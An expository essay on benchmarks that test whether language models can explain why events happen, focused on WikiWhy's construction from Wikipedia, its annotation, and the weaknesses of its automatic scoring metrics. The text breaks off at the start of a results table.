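# Testing whether language models can explain why events happen

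## What does it mean to explain why one event caused another?

A causal-explanation benchmark is a set of test items about why things happen. Each item gives a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text and replies in text) either a cause and its effect or only a "why" question, and the model has to supply the statements that connect the cause to the effect. Researchers build these tests to find out whether a model that has learned many facts also has some grasp of how one fact brings about another. *WIKIWHY* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents one such benchmark, with more than 9,000 items drawn from Wikipedia articles.

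One item concerns the New York subway. The effect is that New York deferred numerous plans for a Second Avenue line during the 20th century, and the cause, according to the Wikipedia passage, was a lack of funds. The item also contains two statements that few encyclopedia writers would spell out: contractors complete construction, and contractors need to be compensated. These two statements are the rationale, which explains why a lack of money delays a railway.

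"Knowing why" can mean three things here. A person may agree that lack of funds delayed the subway when someone else says so. A person may be able to answer "Why did New York defer the plans?", which requires supplying the cause when given only the effect. And a person may be able to explain why lack of funds leads to deferral, which requires the point about contractors. Someone who had read the Wikipedia sentence could do the first two by recalling it, but not the third.

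Philosophers make much the same distinction. Peter Lipton, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), holds that we explain an event by giving its cause, and explain a causal regularity by giving the mechanism that links cause and effect. For example, we explain why smoking causes cancer by describing what smoke does in the body. Lipton also points out that a person can know the cause of something without knowing the cause of that cause. An explanation can therefore stop somewhere and still explain, even though one can always ask a further "why?", such as why contractors need to be paid. Where it should stop is a practical matter, which the annotators in WikiWhy (the paid workers who wrote the rationales) decided for each item.

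WikiWhy uses separate tasks to distinguish naming a cause from explaining how it led to the effect. In the explanation-only task, the model receives the cause and the effect and must write the rationale. In the answer-and-explain task, it receives only the "why" question and must supply both the cause and the rationale.

### What a rationale has to do

Ho and colleagues state the requirement as a formula:

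C ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ ⊢ E

C is the cause, E is the effect, and S₁ to Sₖ are the sentences of the rationale. The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means "entails", which is to say that if everything on its left is true, what is on its right must be true too. Entailment is directional. For example, "all the city's bridges are closed" entails "the city's oldest bridge is closed", but not the reverse.

For the subway, the formula becomes "there was a lack of funds, and contractors complete construction, and contractors need to be compensated, therefore New York deferred the plans." These premises entail the conclusion only in a loose, everyday sense, meaning that a sensible reader who accepts them would expect it. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the city could have borrowed, the contractors could have worked on credit, or the city could have scrapped the plans for good. Nearly any explanation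 of a historical event will rely on this looser kind of entailment.

The formula is also too permissive, because it accepts some rationales that explain nothing. For example, "lack of funds led New York to defer the plans" yields the effect when combined with the cause, but it only restates the link between them. *WIKIWHY* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the same paper, reproduces the instructions to annotators, which ruled out answers that only rephrased "cause leads to effect". The working definition is therefore the formula plus a ban on restating the link. Whether that is enough for a causal explanation is a separate and harder question.

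One of the two forms that rationales take in WikiWhy is a chain of ordered steps. For example, calcium metal is toxic (the effect) because it reacts exothermically with water and acids (the cause). The steps linking them are that exothermic reactions release heat and that intense heat damages tissues. Each step builds on the one before it, and without the step about tissues, nothing connects the heat to toxicity. The steps need not all be events. "Exothermic reactions release heat", for instance, is close to a definition of "exothermic".

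In a rationale set, the statements jointly support the link between cause and effect, and their order does not matter. For example, the Soviet Union traded mostly with its Eastern Bloc neighbours (the cause), so its merchant marine saw little use under Stalin (the effect). Three statements explain the link: Eastern Bloc countries are connected by land, a merchant marine trades by sea, and traders prefer more direct routes. The subway rationale is also a set. Ho and colleagues treat the set as the general form, because any chain becomes a set if its order is ignored.

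A rationale can explain why an effect happened without explaining its size. In a longer chain from the preprint, the cause is the use of coal power in Turkey, and the effect is that Turkey's population lost 1.4 million working days in 2019. The steps between them are that burning coal leads to air pollution, air pollution causes sickness and early death, and sick and dead people cannot work. This explains why people lost working days, but not why they lost 1.4 million rather than half or twice as many. Whether this is a fault depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

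### The contrast that a "why" question leaves out

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026), use the story to show that a "why" question usually has an unstated alternative, which they call a foil. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them. Sutton's answer, though true, explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

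The idea comes from philosophy, particularly from Lipton, whose *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer may explain it by the drought, while a World Health Organization official may cite the government's failure to stock food reserves. Both can be right. The drought may explain why the famine happened this year and not in other years, while the missing reserves may explain why it happened in India and not in another country that also had a drought.

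Lipton's rule is that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between what happened and the foil, the alternative that did not happen. If Smith developed paresis (a paralysis that follows untreated syphilis) and Jones did not, then Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones did not also have syphilis. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from developing it, so the case is a counterexample to a simpler account, in which one explains the effect on its own and then notes that it ruled out the foil. Lipton concedes that his rule is too simple as it stands. It works best for comparing two real cases and is harder to apply to a question such as why the mercury in a thermometer rose instead of falling.

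Under this rule, "lack of funds" is a good answer to why New York deferred the subway line instead of building it, but a poor answer to why it deferred the line instead of abandoning it, since a lack of money could lead to either. It would explain why this line waited while another went ahead only if the other line had money.

A single question can have several good answers, partly because of contrast and partly because an event has many causes. The philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, all acting together. Someone explaining the crash could truthfully mention any of them.

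In conversation people are fairly good at guessing the foil, the alternative that the questioner has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg divided 200 people into four groups and gave them all the same 15 short scenarios. In one scenario Sally opens a window, and somebody asks why. One group chose whether the questioner meant why Sally and not Frank, why open the window and not leave it shut, or why the window and not the air conditioning. The other three groups judged, respectively, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with the judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next). People seem to work out the foil by looking back from the outcome.

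Language models did this less reliably. Llama-3.1-70B's usual choice matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Guessing among the three options would match in about 5. The models had to reply with a single letter, so these figures are weak evidence of how they would answer if they could reason through the scenario first.

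A benchmark makes the intended contrast harder for everybody to guess, because a written test item has no speaker, tone of voice or situation. WikiWhy's annotators had to add names, dates and places until each question made sense by itself, but these details only clarify which subway the question is about, not which contrast is intended. The explanation-only task partly fixes this, since a model given "lack of funds" can infer that the contrast is with building the line. In the answer-and-explain task, however, a model can name a real cause that differs from the annotator's.

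### Choosing, writing and judging

A model can get the right answer through surface association, which means relying on which words or topics tend to occur together instead of on what causes what. Words such as "coal", "pollution" and "sickness" appear near one another in the text that models learn from, so a model could produce the sentence "burning coal leads to air pollution" using either surface association or causal knowledge. The difference between the two is direction, since "air pollution leads to burning coal" contains the same words but is false. Test designers can choose from three formats, which differ considerably in how far they allow a model to succeed through surface association.

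The oldest of these methods is to have the model choose between answers. The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), which Roemmele and colleagues proposed in 2011, presents a sentence such as "The women met for coffee", asks for its cause or its effect, and offers two candidates. Answers are easy to score, and random guessing is right half the time. But suppose the subway item offered "contractors need to be compensated" and "Second Avenue runs through Manhattan". A model could choose correctly just because "compensated" is close in meaning to "funds". A correct choice shows that something in the options pointed to the right answer, but not what it was.

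Ho and colleagues made WikiWhy a writing test for similar reasons. They cite research on students which found that multiple-choice questions "obscure nuance in student thinking", and they note that a system may retrieve the correct supporting sentence for the wrong reason. They also point out that psychology treats recall and recognition as different processes, and suggest that neural networks may show a similar difference because biology inspired them. That analogy is weak, but the practical argument does not depend on it. A model that has to write the rationale must come up with the idea about contractors itself, and if it goes wrong, a reader can see whether it skipped a step, restated the question or asserted something false.

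Asking a model to write an explanation has its own weakness, because there is no single right answer to check against. *Learning to Explain* (Nie, Bennett and Goodman, 2019) removed the options from COPA items and had small neural networks write the cause. For the item "The woman gave the man her phone number because", the original answer was "She was attracted to him", and one of the better models wrote that she was too busy to be bothered by the man. Human raters on average ranked the model's answer higher, though they preferred the original answers across the COPA items as a whole. Nie and colleagues concluded that one phenomenon can have many explanations, and that a model should aim for a plausible one rather than a copy of the original. However, surface association is good at producing plausible explanations. A writing test removes the hints in ready-made options, but a model can still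 assemble its answer from familiar word patterns or repeat memorized text.

In the remaining format, the model receives a complete proposed explanation and judges whether it is correct. This format gives the tester the most control, because the tester can change one part of the explanation and leave the rest alone. For example, the tester can reverse the direction of a step, or replace the statement about contractors with the one about Manhattan, which is true and on topic but does not help explain the event. A model that judges only by topic will accept the replacement. However, a model that guesses will be right about half the time, and a model that always answers "yes" will get every sound explanation right. Judging an explanation correctly also does not show that the model could have come up with it.

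### Earlier datasets

People ask search engines many causal questions. In *CausalQA*, Bondarenko, Wolska and colleagues (2022) searched a log of about 1.5 billion question-like queries typed into the Russian search engine Yandex in 2012. They found about 81.7 million causal questions, or roughly 5%, of which 50 million were "why" questions. They call 5% a minimum, which is reasonable because their word-matching rules caught only 80% of the causal questions in a hand-labelled sample from other datasets. But many of the Yandex queries were not requests for explanations in WikiWhy's sense. Users frequently asked why they could not log in to the social network VKontakte. They also asked 11 million "what happens if" questions, and a manual check of 1,000 of these suggested that about 90% were about the meaning of dreams.

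Several groups had collected explanations before WikiWhy. ELI5 (2019) contains about 270,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with answers that readers had voted up. The answers are long and often detailed, but because the questions are open-ended, it is hard to judge whether a new answer is as good as the original. *TellMeWhy* (Lal, Chambers and colleagues, 2021) ties its questions to short stories, which narrows the range of good answers. It collects direct answers without the steps in between, so it is closer to a test of reading comprehension.

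Other datasets give a rationale for the answer to an ordinary question. CoS-E (2019) has 9,500 explanations for multiple-choice questions about common sense, most of them a single step long. EntailmentBank (2021) provides a full tree for each of 1,840 school science questions, showing which statements combine into each intermediate conclusion and finally into the answer. Ho and colleagues decided against trees for WikiWhy because they wanted natural sentences and a format that large numbers of paid annotators could manage. WikiWhy therefore has less information about the order of its steps than EntailmentBank, but it covers 11 topics rather than one.

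## How is a set of causes, effects and explanations made from Wikipedia?

Ho and colleagues built WikiWhy from a copy of the English Wikipedia dated 23 May 2022. They kept only the articles that Wikipedia's editors rate as good and searched them for passages containing words such as "because". Paid workers then turned these passages into cause-effect pairs and wrote a rationale for each pair. Researchers later compare a model's answer with this rationale, which serves as the reference explanation.

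### Choosing the articles

A Good Article has passed a review for accuracy, neutrality, breadth, stability and clear writing. About six months before the snapshot, Wikipedia's good articles page listed 35,338 of them, or about 1 in 182 English articles. Ho and colleagues chose these articles so that the benchmark would not test models on misinformation or one-sided opinions.

The review is fairly light. Any editor may nominate an article, and any other editor may pick it from a queue and assess it. The Signpost (2008), a newspaper about Wikipedia, noted that one editor usually does the whole review, while several review a featured article, which is a higher grade. Wikipedia takes an article off the good list once it becomes featured, so a dataset drawn from that list leaves out about 6,000 of Wikipedia's best articles.

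Neutrality doesn't guarantee true causes either, because a neutral article reports people's opinions and names who holds them. Ho and colleagues' screenshot of the workers' interface shows a passage about Chrissie Watts, a character in the British soap opera EastEnders. The only "because" in the passage comes from a newspaper critic, who felt that the show was improving "mainly because" Chrissie was doing her best to rescue a storyline. Wikipedia can report this opinion accurately even if the critic is wrong about the show. A worker who wrote down "EastEnders improved" as the effect would be presenting the critic's opinion as fact.

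Wikipedia also contains plain errors. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often one statement in the encyclopedia contradicts another. They drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024 and searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. For this they used CLAIRE, a system in which a language model runs searches and compares the results. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence). The true rate is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

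Semnani and colleagues sorted a separate collection of 331 contradictions by type, and 55% were about figures or dates, including 23% in which the two numbers differed by one. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article gave a birth date that made him 34. Such errors would matter little for most WikiWhy items. If Turkey had lost 1.5 million working days to coal in 2019 instead of 1.4 million, the explanation about air pollution would work equally well.

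A search for contradictions is much worse at finding wrong causes. If one article attributes a war to a trade dispute and another attributes it to a royal succession, they don't contradict each other, because a war can have both causes. The 3.3% is therefore a poor measure of how often Wikipedia is wrong about why something happened. It also covers the whole encyclopedia, and the rate for Good Articles may well be lower.

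Still, contradictions get into datasets built on Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found them in 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a set of questions with short answers, and in 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset. They didn't check WikiWhy. If facts were independent and Good Articles were no better than the rest, an item with three facts would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one that Wikipedia contradicts elsewhere.

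### Searching for "because"

A causal connective is a word or phrase that marks a causal statement. Ho and colleagues searched the Good Articles for seven of them: "because", "due to", "therefore", "consequently", "resulted in", "resulting in" and "as a result". They left out "since" and "as", which are very common but often not causal. "She has lived there since 1990" is about time, and "she works as a nurse" is about a role. *A Survey on Extraction of Causal Relations from Natural Language Text* (2021) lists "as" among both explicit causal links and ambiguous connectives. Leaving both words out was sensible, since workers would otherwise have had to reject many useless passages.

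A passage can contain one of the seven connectives without describing a cause and an effect, although Ho and colleagues write that a connective "guarantees" both. "The bridge is due to open in May" contains "due to" but no cause. "The number ends in zero and is therefore even" gives a reason for believing that the number is even, not a cause that made it even. Elsewhere they call the search "a very simple heuristic", and they gave workers a button for skipping passages without a causal relation, so they didn't rely on the guarantee in practice.

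The search also misses many causal links. *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016) describes a collection of news articles in which annotators marked 318 causal links between events. Only 180 of these used a causal signal such as "because of", while others used verbs such as "force". A search for signals alone would have missed about 43% of the links, and WikiWhy's list of seven signals would probably have missed more. The share for Wikipedia could be quite different, since these links came from news articles.

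More recent rules for annotators include kinds of causal link that WikiWhy's search misses. *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical texts, counts causal verbs such as "promotes", "reduces" and "prevents", nouns such as "reason", and relations with no marker at all if a reader can infer them from the wording or context. WikiWhy's search would miss a sentence such as "The levee prevented a flood", so it probably has fewer items than it could about why something did *not* happen.

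A large advantage of searching for connectives is that somebody has already stated the cause in writing. The worker doesn't have to work out why New York deferred its subway line, and a reader who doubts the answer can look it up. The disadvantage is that the benchmark contains only causes that Wikipedia states, usually within a sentence or two of the effect. A model that has read the article may simply recall the answer, a problem discussed in a later section. The benchmark may also underrepresent obvious links, since people seldom write "because" in cases like "the driver fell asleep and the car left the road".

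Causal pairs can be extracted from Wikipedia by starting from events instead of connectives, as *WikiCausal* (Hassanzadeh, 2024) does. It took 50 broad types of event from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and collected 68,391 articles about events of those types. Software must then work out from the articles which types of event cause which. This approach can find a causal link however the writer phrased it. But it produces only links between events, not reasons why one leads to the other, so somebody would still have to write the explanations.

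### Turning a passage into a question

In the first stage, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each saw a random passage with its connective highlighted. They wrote down the cause and the effect, then turned the effect into a "why" question whose answer was the cause. In the instructions' example, the cause is a drug overdose, the effect is that the actor Heath Ledger died, and the question is "Why did Heath Ledger die?" Ho and colleagues accepted only workers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States who had an approval rate of at least 96% on earlier tasks. Pay averaged 12 dollars an hour.

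Most of the instructions were about adding enough detail to the question that a reader would not have to ask "which one?". "Why was the river diverted?" is too vague because there are many rivers. The question needs this detail because the model is not given the passage. If it were, the benchmark would mostly measure reading comprehension. Ho and colleagues say they paid people instead of extracting the pairs with software mainly because the questions needed this rewriting.

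Adding details can also introduce mistakes. In one of the six sample items that Ho and colleagues print, the effect is "Don Felder had doubts about the 1997 Eagles song Hotel California". The Eagles released that single in 1977. The effect is also missing what Felder had doubts about, though the cause (the song was longer than most songs on the radio) suggests that he doubted it would get airplay. The wrong year may have come from the worker or from somewhere else, but the check for Good Article status did not prevent it.

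Another loss occurs when a passage gives several causes. In one item, aluminum production costs "changed" in the late 20th century because of advances in technology, lower energy prices, a favorable exchange rate and lower alumina prices, but the rationale deals only with technology. Keeping the causes together is normal practice, and *PubMedCausal* has a rule requiring it when the text presents several factors as jointly explaining an effect. The effect in the aluminum item is also vague, since readers must infer from the cause and the rationale that costs fell. Ho and colleagues picked this item by hand as one of four examples to show GPT-3, the strongest model they tested, what an explanation should look like.

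Workers could also skip passages they found too difficult. This was reasonable, since a worker who doesn't understand a passage will not explain it well, but it means the dataset favors events that non-specialists find easy to follow.

### Writing the rationale

In the second stage, a worker received a finished cause-effect pair and explained how the cause led to the effect. The interface offered the same question in four wordings, such as "Why did [cause] lead to [effect]?" and "Why is [effect] a consequence of [cause]?", and the worker chose one to answer. The worker entered each step or sentence of the explanation in a separate box, and could read the original passage and follow a link to the full article.

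The instructions told workers not to restate the cause and effect, with the comment "We already know this!" Some workers seem to have restated them anyway. When GPT-3 made the same mistake, Ho and colleagues considered whether a model might have learned it from similar errors in the training set. They ruled this out for GPT-3, which had seen only the four chosen examples, but accepted that the data might contain some restatements.

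Some rationales nearly restate the cause and effect. In one item, the effect is that people can often see red maple buds from a distance, and the cause is the buds' large size and reddish tint. The rationale is that red stands out from a distance, so if the buds are red, you can see them from a distance. It adds only that red stands out, and it ignores the buds' size. A reader might accept it anyway, because there isn't much more to explain.

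A more serious difficulty is that Wikipedia supports the cause and effect, but the worker supplies the rationale from general knowledge, a search or a guess. The interface gives the example of Stephen Chbosky, who directed *The Perks of Being a Wallflower* and turned down the chance to direct *The Fault in Our Stars* because, according to the Wikipedia passage, the two films were similar. The example rationale adds that directing both could have endangered his Academy Award nomination for *Perks* and made him look like a one-trick pony. The passage mentions neither a nomination nor any worry about his reputation, and Chbosky may just have wanted to do something new.

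Other published items contain similar guesses. Takashi Yamazaki modeled his film *Lupin III: The First* on the older film *The Castle of Cagliostro*, and the reason given in the rationale is "national pride". Homer P. Rainey lost his post at the University of Texas in 1944 because of his liberal views. The rationale for this item begins "If the University of Texas is conservative", without establishing whether the university was conservative.

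These guesses matter more for some items than for others. "Contractors need to be compensated" and "Eastern Bloc countries are connected by land" need no citation, since almost any adult can judge them. Ho and colleagues were mainly interested in this sort of unstated common knowledge, and a worker is as good a source for it as an encyclopedia. But when a claim is about what one person wanted on one occasion, common sense can make it plausible but can't show that it is true. Nobody has counted how many WikiWhy rationales depend on such claims.

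Each pair also has only one reference explanation, so a model's good explanation can look wrong because it differs from the one the worker wrote. Another worker given the Chbosky pair might have written that directors like variety, or that audiences tire of similar films, and either would be a fair answer. Collecting several references per pair would have reduced the problem but cost several times as much.

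### Checking the work

Ho and colleagues limited how many entries a new worker could submit before somebody checked that worker's annotations by hand. The limit was 20 in the first stage and 10 in the second. This kept a careless worker from adding hundreds of bad entries before anyone noticed. For the second stage, the team also kept a separate list of workers who had shown that they could write good explanations. A separate list made sense because finding a cause in a sentence and explaining it are different skills.

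After workers passed this check, their first-stage entries went through another round of manual validation. For the second stage, undergraduate students read explanations from approved workers, marked each as satisfying or not, and corrected minor errors. The reviewed explanations became the development set, which researchers use to adjust a model, and the test set, which they use to measure its final performance. The rest became the training set.

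The test set is therefore more reliable than the training set, as it should be. An error in one of the 7,397 training items makes little difference, but an error in one of the 1,005 test items can cause a good answer to be marked as bad. However, "satisfying" only describes how an explanation reads, so a student could find the guess about Chbosky's reputation satisfying without knowing whether it was true.

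It is also unclear how consistent the students were. Dataset builders often report Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. *METER* (2026), a later test of causal reasoning about a given passage, reports 0.71 for the editing of its items and 0.75 for their final selection. Ho and colleagues give no such figure for their reference explanations. Annotators can agree on something false, but low agreement would at least have suggested that they understood "satisfying" differently.

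Even experts can disagree about whether an item is faulty. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports widespread problems in three other causal benchmarks, including missing information, ambiguous questions and wrong answers. One example, from a benchmark called CLadder, uses made-up words: jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and there are no other causal relationships. The probability of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt, and CLadder's answer is "no". *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* calls the item unanswerable because it gives no probabilities for yupt. But "no" seems to be correct, because jyka can affect kwox only through yupt and doesn't change the probability of kwox. People will disagree more often about less simple items, such as why a director turned down a film.

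### The finished dataset

The first public version of WikiWhy appeared on 24 February 2023, and a revised one followed four days later. Ho and colleagues stored the questions and answers in separate files to make it less likely that a model would be trained on them together.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries | 9,406 |
| Training set | 7,397 |
| Development set | 1,004 |
| Test set | 1,005 |
| Rationale sentences | 14,238 |
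| Average sentences per rationale | 1.51 |
| Rationales with two or more sentences | 36% |

Most rationales are thus a single sentence, and the remaining 36% average about 2.4 sentences each. The six examples that Ho and colleagues printed to illustrate the most frequent topics are longer than most, with two or three sentences each.

The rationales are short partly because of the instructions. The interface included the tip that "most explanations are fairly short (1 or 2 entries)", and workers followed it. Mechanical Turk usually pays by the task, so workers may also have had little reason to add a third step. One sentence can be enough, as it nearly is for the maple buds. But the distinction between a chain and a rationale set applies only to the 36% with more than one sentence. For the rest, the benchmark tests whether a model can find one missing step.

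Natural sciences have the most entries of the 11 topics, with 2,952, followed by media with 1,773, music with 1,070 and history with 1,023. Mathematics has only 27. The topic counts add up to 10,016, more than the number of entries, so some entries apparently count under two topics. Ho and colleagues also give a percentage for each topic. Their description is unclear, but this seems to be the share of the topic's Good Articles that are in the dataset. If so, the dataset includes about 77% of the Good Articles on natural sciences and 23% of those on music.

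The mix of topics affects how much one can trust the rationales. Media, music, arts and literature make up about 39% of the topic count, and articles on these subjects describe many decisions by directors, singers and writers. A worker explaining a decision often has to guess at a motive. In the natural sciences, the worker is more likely to need a general fact, such as that rocks expand and contract as the temperature changes. Scoring the science items separately could show how a model handles mechanisms rather than motives.

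### What a later team threw out

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reused WikiWhy in *CHECKWHY* to build a different test, in which a model judges whether a set of statements supports a causal claim. They first filtered the 9,406 cause-effect pairs and kept 7,403, dropping 21%.

The filter removed pairs for several reasons, so the 21% figure isn't an error rate. A parser, software that analyzes grammar, first checked for causes or effects with no predicate (the part of a sentence that contains the verb). Annotators could then discard a pair as "not a valid causal relation, incomplete, or redundant". Si and colleagues don't report how many pairs were removed for each reason. A pair with a missing verb may still be sound. In the subway item, for example, the cause is "lack of funds", which has no predicate but is easy to understand.

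A strict version of the grammar rule would have removed far more than 21% if the printed examples are typical, because four of the six have causes without a verb, such as "the use of coal power in Turkey". Either these examples are unusual or the parser was lenient. One of the examples that Si and colleagues wrote into their instructions for GPT-4 also has a cause without a verb, "Virtue of compassion for all living things in Buddhism", which is some evidence that the parser was lenient.

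Si and colleagues therefore rejected between zero and 21% of the pairs as causally invalid at this step. A pair that survived may still contain a wrong date, or an opinion presented as a cause, because the annotators judged whether the pair made sense and was complete but didn't check it against other sources. The filter also applied only to the pairs, and not to the rationales, which GPT-4 expanded into longer arguments in the next step. The 79% of pairs that remained therefore doesn't measure how many of the workers' explanations were correct.

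## How can a written explanation be scored?

The most direct way to score an explanation is to ask people whether it is correct. Ho and colleagues gave three undergraduates random samples of 50 explanations and told them to mark an explanation as correct only if it was complete and satisfying. Human-rated correctness is the share of explanations that raters accept. People have to repeat this work for every new model, and 50 explanations is a small sample, so an acceptance rate of 66%, for instance, has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Ho and colleagues therefore also wanted a score that software could compute for all 1,005 test items.

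### Counting matching sentences

The software splits a model's explanation and the reference explanation into sentences, treating each sentence as one idea, and measures how similar each of the model's sentences is to each reference sentence. It does this with BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn every word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence and combines these similarities into one score. Ho and colleagues count two sentences as a match if the score is above 0.64.

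Precision is the share of the model's sentences that match something in the reference, so it falls when a model pads its answer. Recall is the share of the reference sentences that the model covers, so it falls when a model leaves out steps. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take the item about coal power and lost working days in Turkey, whose reference explanation has three steps:

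- Burning coal leads to air pollution.
- Air pollution makes people sick and kills some of them early.
- People who are sick or have died can't work.

Suppose that a model writes four sentences:

- Turkey gets much of its electricity from coal.
- Coal power stations pollute the air.
- Polluted air makes people ill and shortens their lives.
- Turkey has many large cities.

If the sentences about pollution and illness match the reference and the other two don't, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. The model has left out the step about work, which the explanation needs to account for the lost working days. But every step has the same weight, so leaving out the step about pollution instead would give the same score.

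Because some rationales are chains, Ho and colleagues also compute an ordered version of F1. The software labels each matching sentence with the reference step it matches, then finds the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of reference steps that the model gives in the right order, ignoring any sentences in between. In the example, this series has two steps, so F1 stays at 0.57. If the model had mentioned illness before pollution, only one of the two sentences would count, so precision would be 1/4, recall 1/3 and F1 0.29.

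Halving the score for a change of order is harsh, because "Polluted air makes people ill. Coal power stations pollute the air" contains the same information as before, and most readers would follow it. The penalty makes no sense for a rationale set, whose statements have no fixed order. Yet Ho and colleagues report both versions of the score for each model without separating chains from sets.

Sentence order seldom matters in practice, because 64% of the reference explanations are a single sentence. The ordered and unordered scores can still differ on these items, because when a model makes the same point twice, unordered precision counts both sentences as correct and ordered precision counts only one. GPT-3's best F1 was 0.37 unordered and 0.33 ordered.

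Writing style also affects the score. A model might put the whole chain into one sentence: "Burning coal pollutes the air, which makes people too ill to work." The unordered version can give this sentence credit for several reference steps because it counts covered steps separately from matching sentences. The ordered version seems to give it credit for only one step.

A more basic problem is that BERTScore measures whether two sentences are about the same things, not whether they are true. The reversed claim "air pollution leads to burning coal" would probably count as a match for the first reference step. Ho and colleagues don't report testing reversed or negated sentences.

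### What the correlations show

To check the score, Ho and colleagues had three undergraduates compare models' explanations with the references. For each pair, the students answered yes or no to whether the model's explanation was similar to the reference and whether it was valid or correct. Adding up the students' answers gave each explanation a similarity rating and a correctness rating. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Ho and colleagues conclude that comparison with the reference is a "useful proxy for explanation quality".

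That supports comparison by people but not scoring by F1, because both of the ratings behind the 0.82 came from the students. Ordered F1, which is computed by software, had a correlation of 0.35 with the students' similarity ratings, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation in those ratings. Ho and colleagues mention other, weaker correlations but give no figure for the correlation between F1 and correctness.

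The two published correlations are consistent with any correlation between F1 and correctness from −0.25 to 0.82. If F1 is related to correctness only through similarity, the correlation would be 0.82 × 0.35, or about 0.29.

Both published figures may also be somewhat too high. The same students answered both questions about each pair, so a student who disliked an explanation may have answered "no" twice. Ho and colleagues also used correlation with the human ratings to choose among similarity measures and thresholds, including the 0.64 threshold. Unless they set some ratings aside for the final check, the 0.35 partly reflects that tuning.

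A score that is poor at judging single explanations can still be useful for comparing models, because random errors average out over a thousand items. GPT-3 scored higher than the older GPT-2 on F1, as it did with human raters. But averaging doesn't help if the score consistently favors one model's way of writing.

### Measuring how much an explanation helps

A score could avoid the reference explanation altogether. Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *e-CARE*, designed one for a dataset that pairs causal facts with general principles. One fact is that Tom held a copper block over a fire and burnt his fingers, and the principle is that copper is a good thermal conductor. Their Causal Explanation Quality (CEQ) score starts from the idea that a good explanation should make a true causal link look stronger. Software estimates the strength of the link with and without the explanation, and the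 score is the difference:

CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

C is the cause, E the effect, X the explanation and cs the causal strength, which should be 1 for a certain link and 0 for none. To include the explanation, the software adds its words to either the cause or the effect, whichever gives the higher result:

cs(C, E | X) = max[cs(C + X, E), cs(C, E + X)]

The strength for two texts comes from the strengths of their word pairs. The software adds up cs(w, v) for every word w in the cause and every word v in the effect, then divides by the total number of words in both texts. For a single pair of words the formula is:

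cs(w, v) = Count(w, v) / (Count(w) × Count(v)^0.66)

Count(w, v) is how often the words w and v occur together in a large collection of text. Dividing by each word's own count keeps very common words from scoring high just because they occur with so many other words.

In an example with invented numbers, the cause is "heated copper" and the effect is "burnt fingers". The pair "heated" and "burnt" has a strength of 0.4, and the other pairs have none. The causal strength is 0.4 divided by four words, or 0.1. The explanation "copper conducts heat" is then added to the cause. If "conducts" has a strength of 0.3 with "burnt", and "heat" has 0.7, the total rises to 1.4. Dividing by seven words gives 0.2. If adding the explanation to the effect instead gives no more than 0.2, CEQ is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

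The explanation "heat conducts copper" would also score 0.1, because the formula ignores word order. With the same invented numbers, "heat heat heat" would score about 0.26. CEQ therefore measures surface association, whereas a test of causal explanation is supposed to measure more than that.

One of GPT-2's answers shows the problem. It had to explain why a doctor raised the level of lysozyme in a patient with a bacterial infection. GPT-2 wrote that lysozyme is a chemical the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* produces to kill bacteria. The part about killing bacteria is relevant, but the human body makes its own lysozyme, so this is a poor account of where the substance comes from. The answer had a CEQ of 0.193, while human-written explanations averaged 0.144.

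Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.247 between CEQ and people's judgments of whether an explanation explained its causal fact. This was much better than the 0.032 for BLEU, an older score that counts the word sequences an answer shares with the reference. But 0.247 is still low, because it means CEQ accounts for about 6% of the variation in the judgments. The reported p-value of 0.013 implies a sample of about 100 explanations, which would put the true correlation between about 0.05 and 0.42.

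The CEQ values themselves are also in some doubt. Du and colleagues report two average scores for the same GPT-2 model, 0.105 in one table and 0.035 in another, although its BLEU score and human ratings are identical in both. The first value is exactly three times the second, so the cause may be a difference in scaling, but they don't explain the discrepancy. Anyone comparing a new model with GPT-2 has to guess which value to use.

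### Similar wording, different answers

The models in these validation studies were weak by current standards. With stronger models, similarity scores can even put the systems in the wrong order. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, asked models 15,000 "why" questions about particular people, places and events, and scored the answers in two ways. Software measured how similar each answer was to the accepted answers, keeping the highest score if there were several. Separately, the model GPT-4o judged whether the answer was logically equivalent to any of them. These are the results for the half of the questions that concern less well-known subjects:

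| Model | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | Judged correct |
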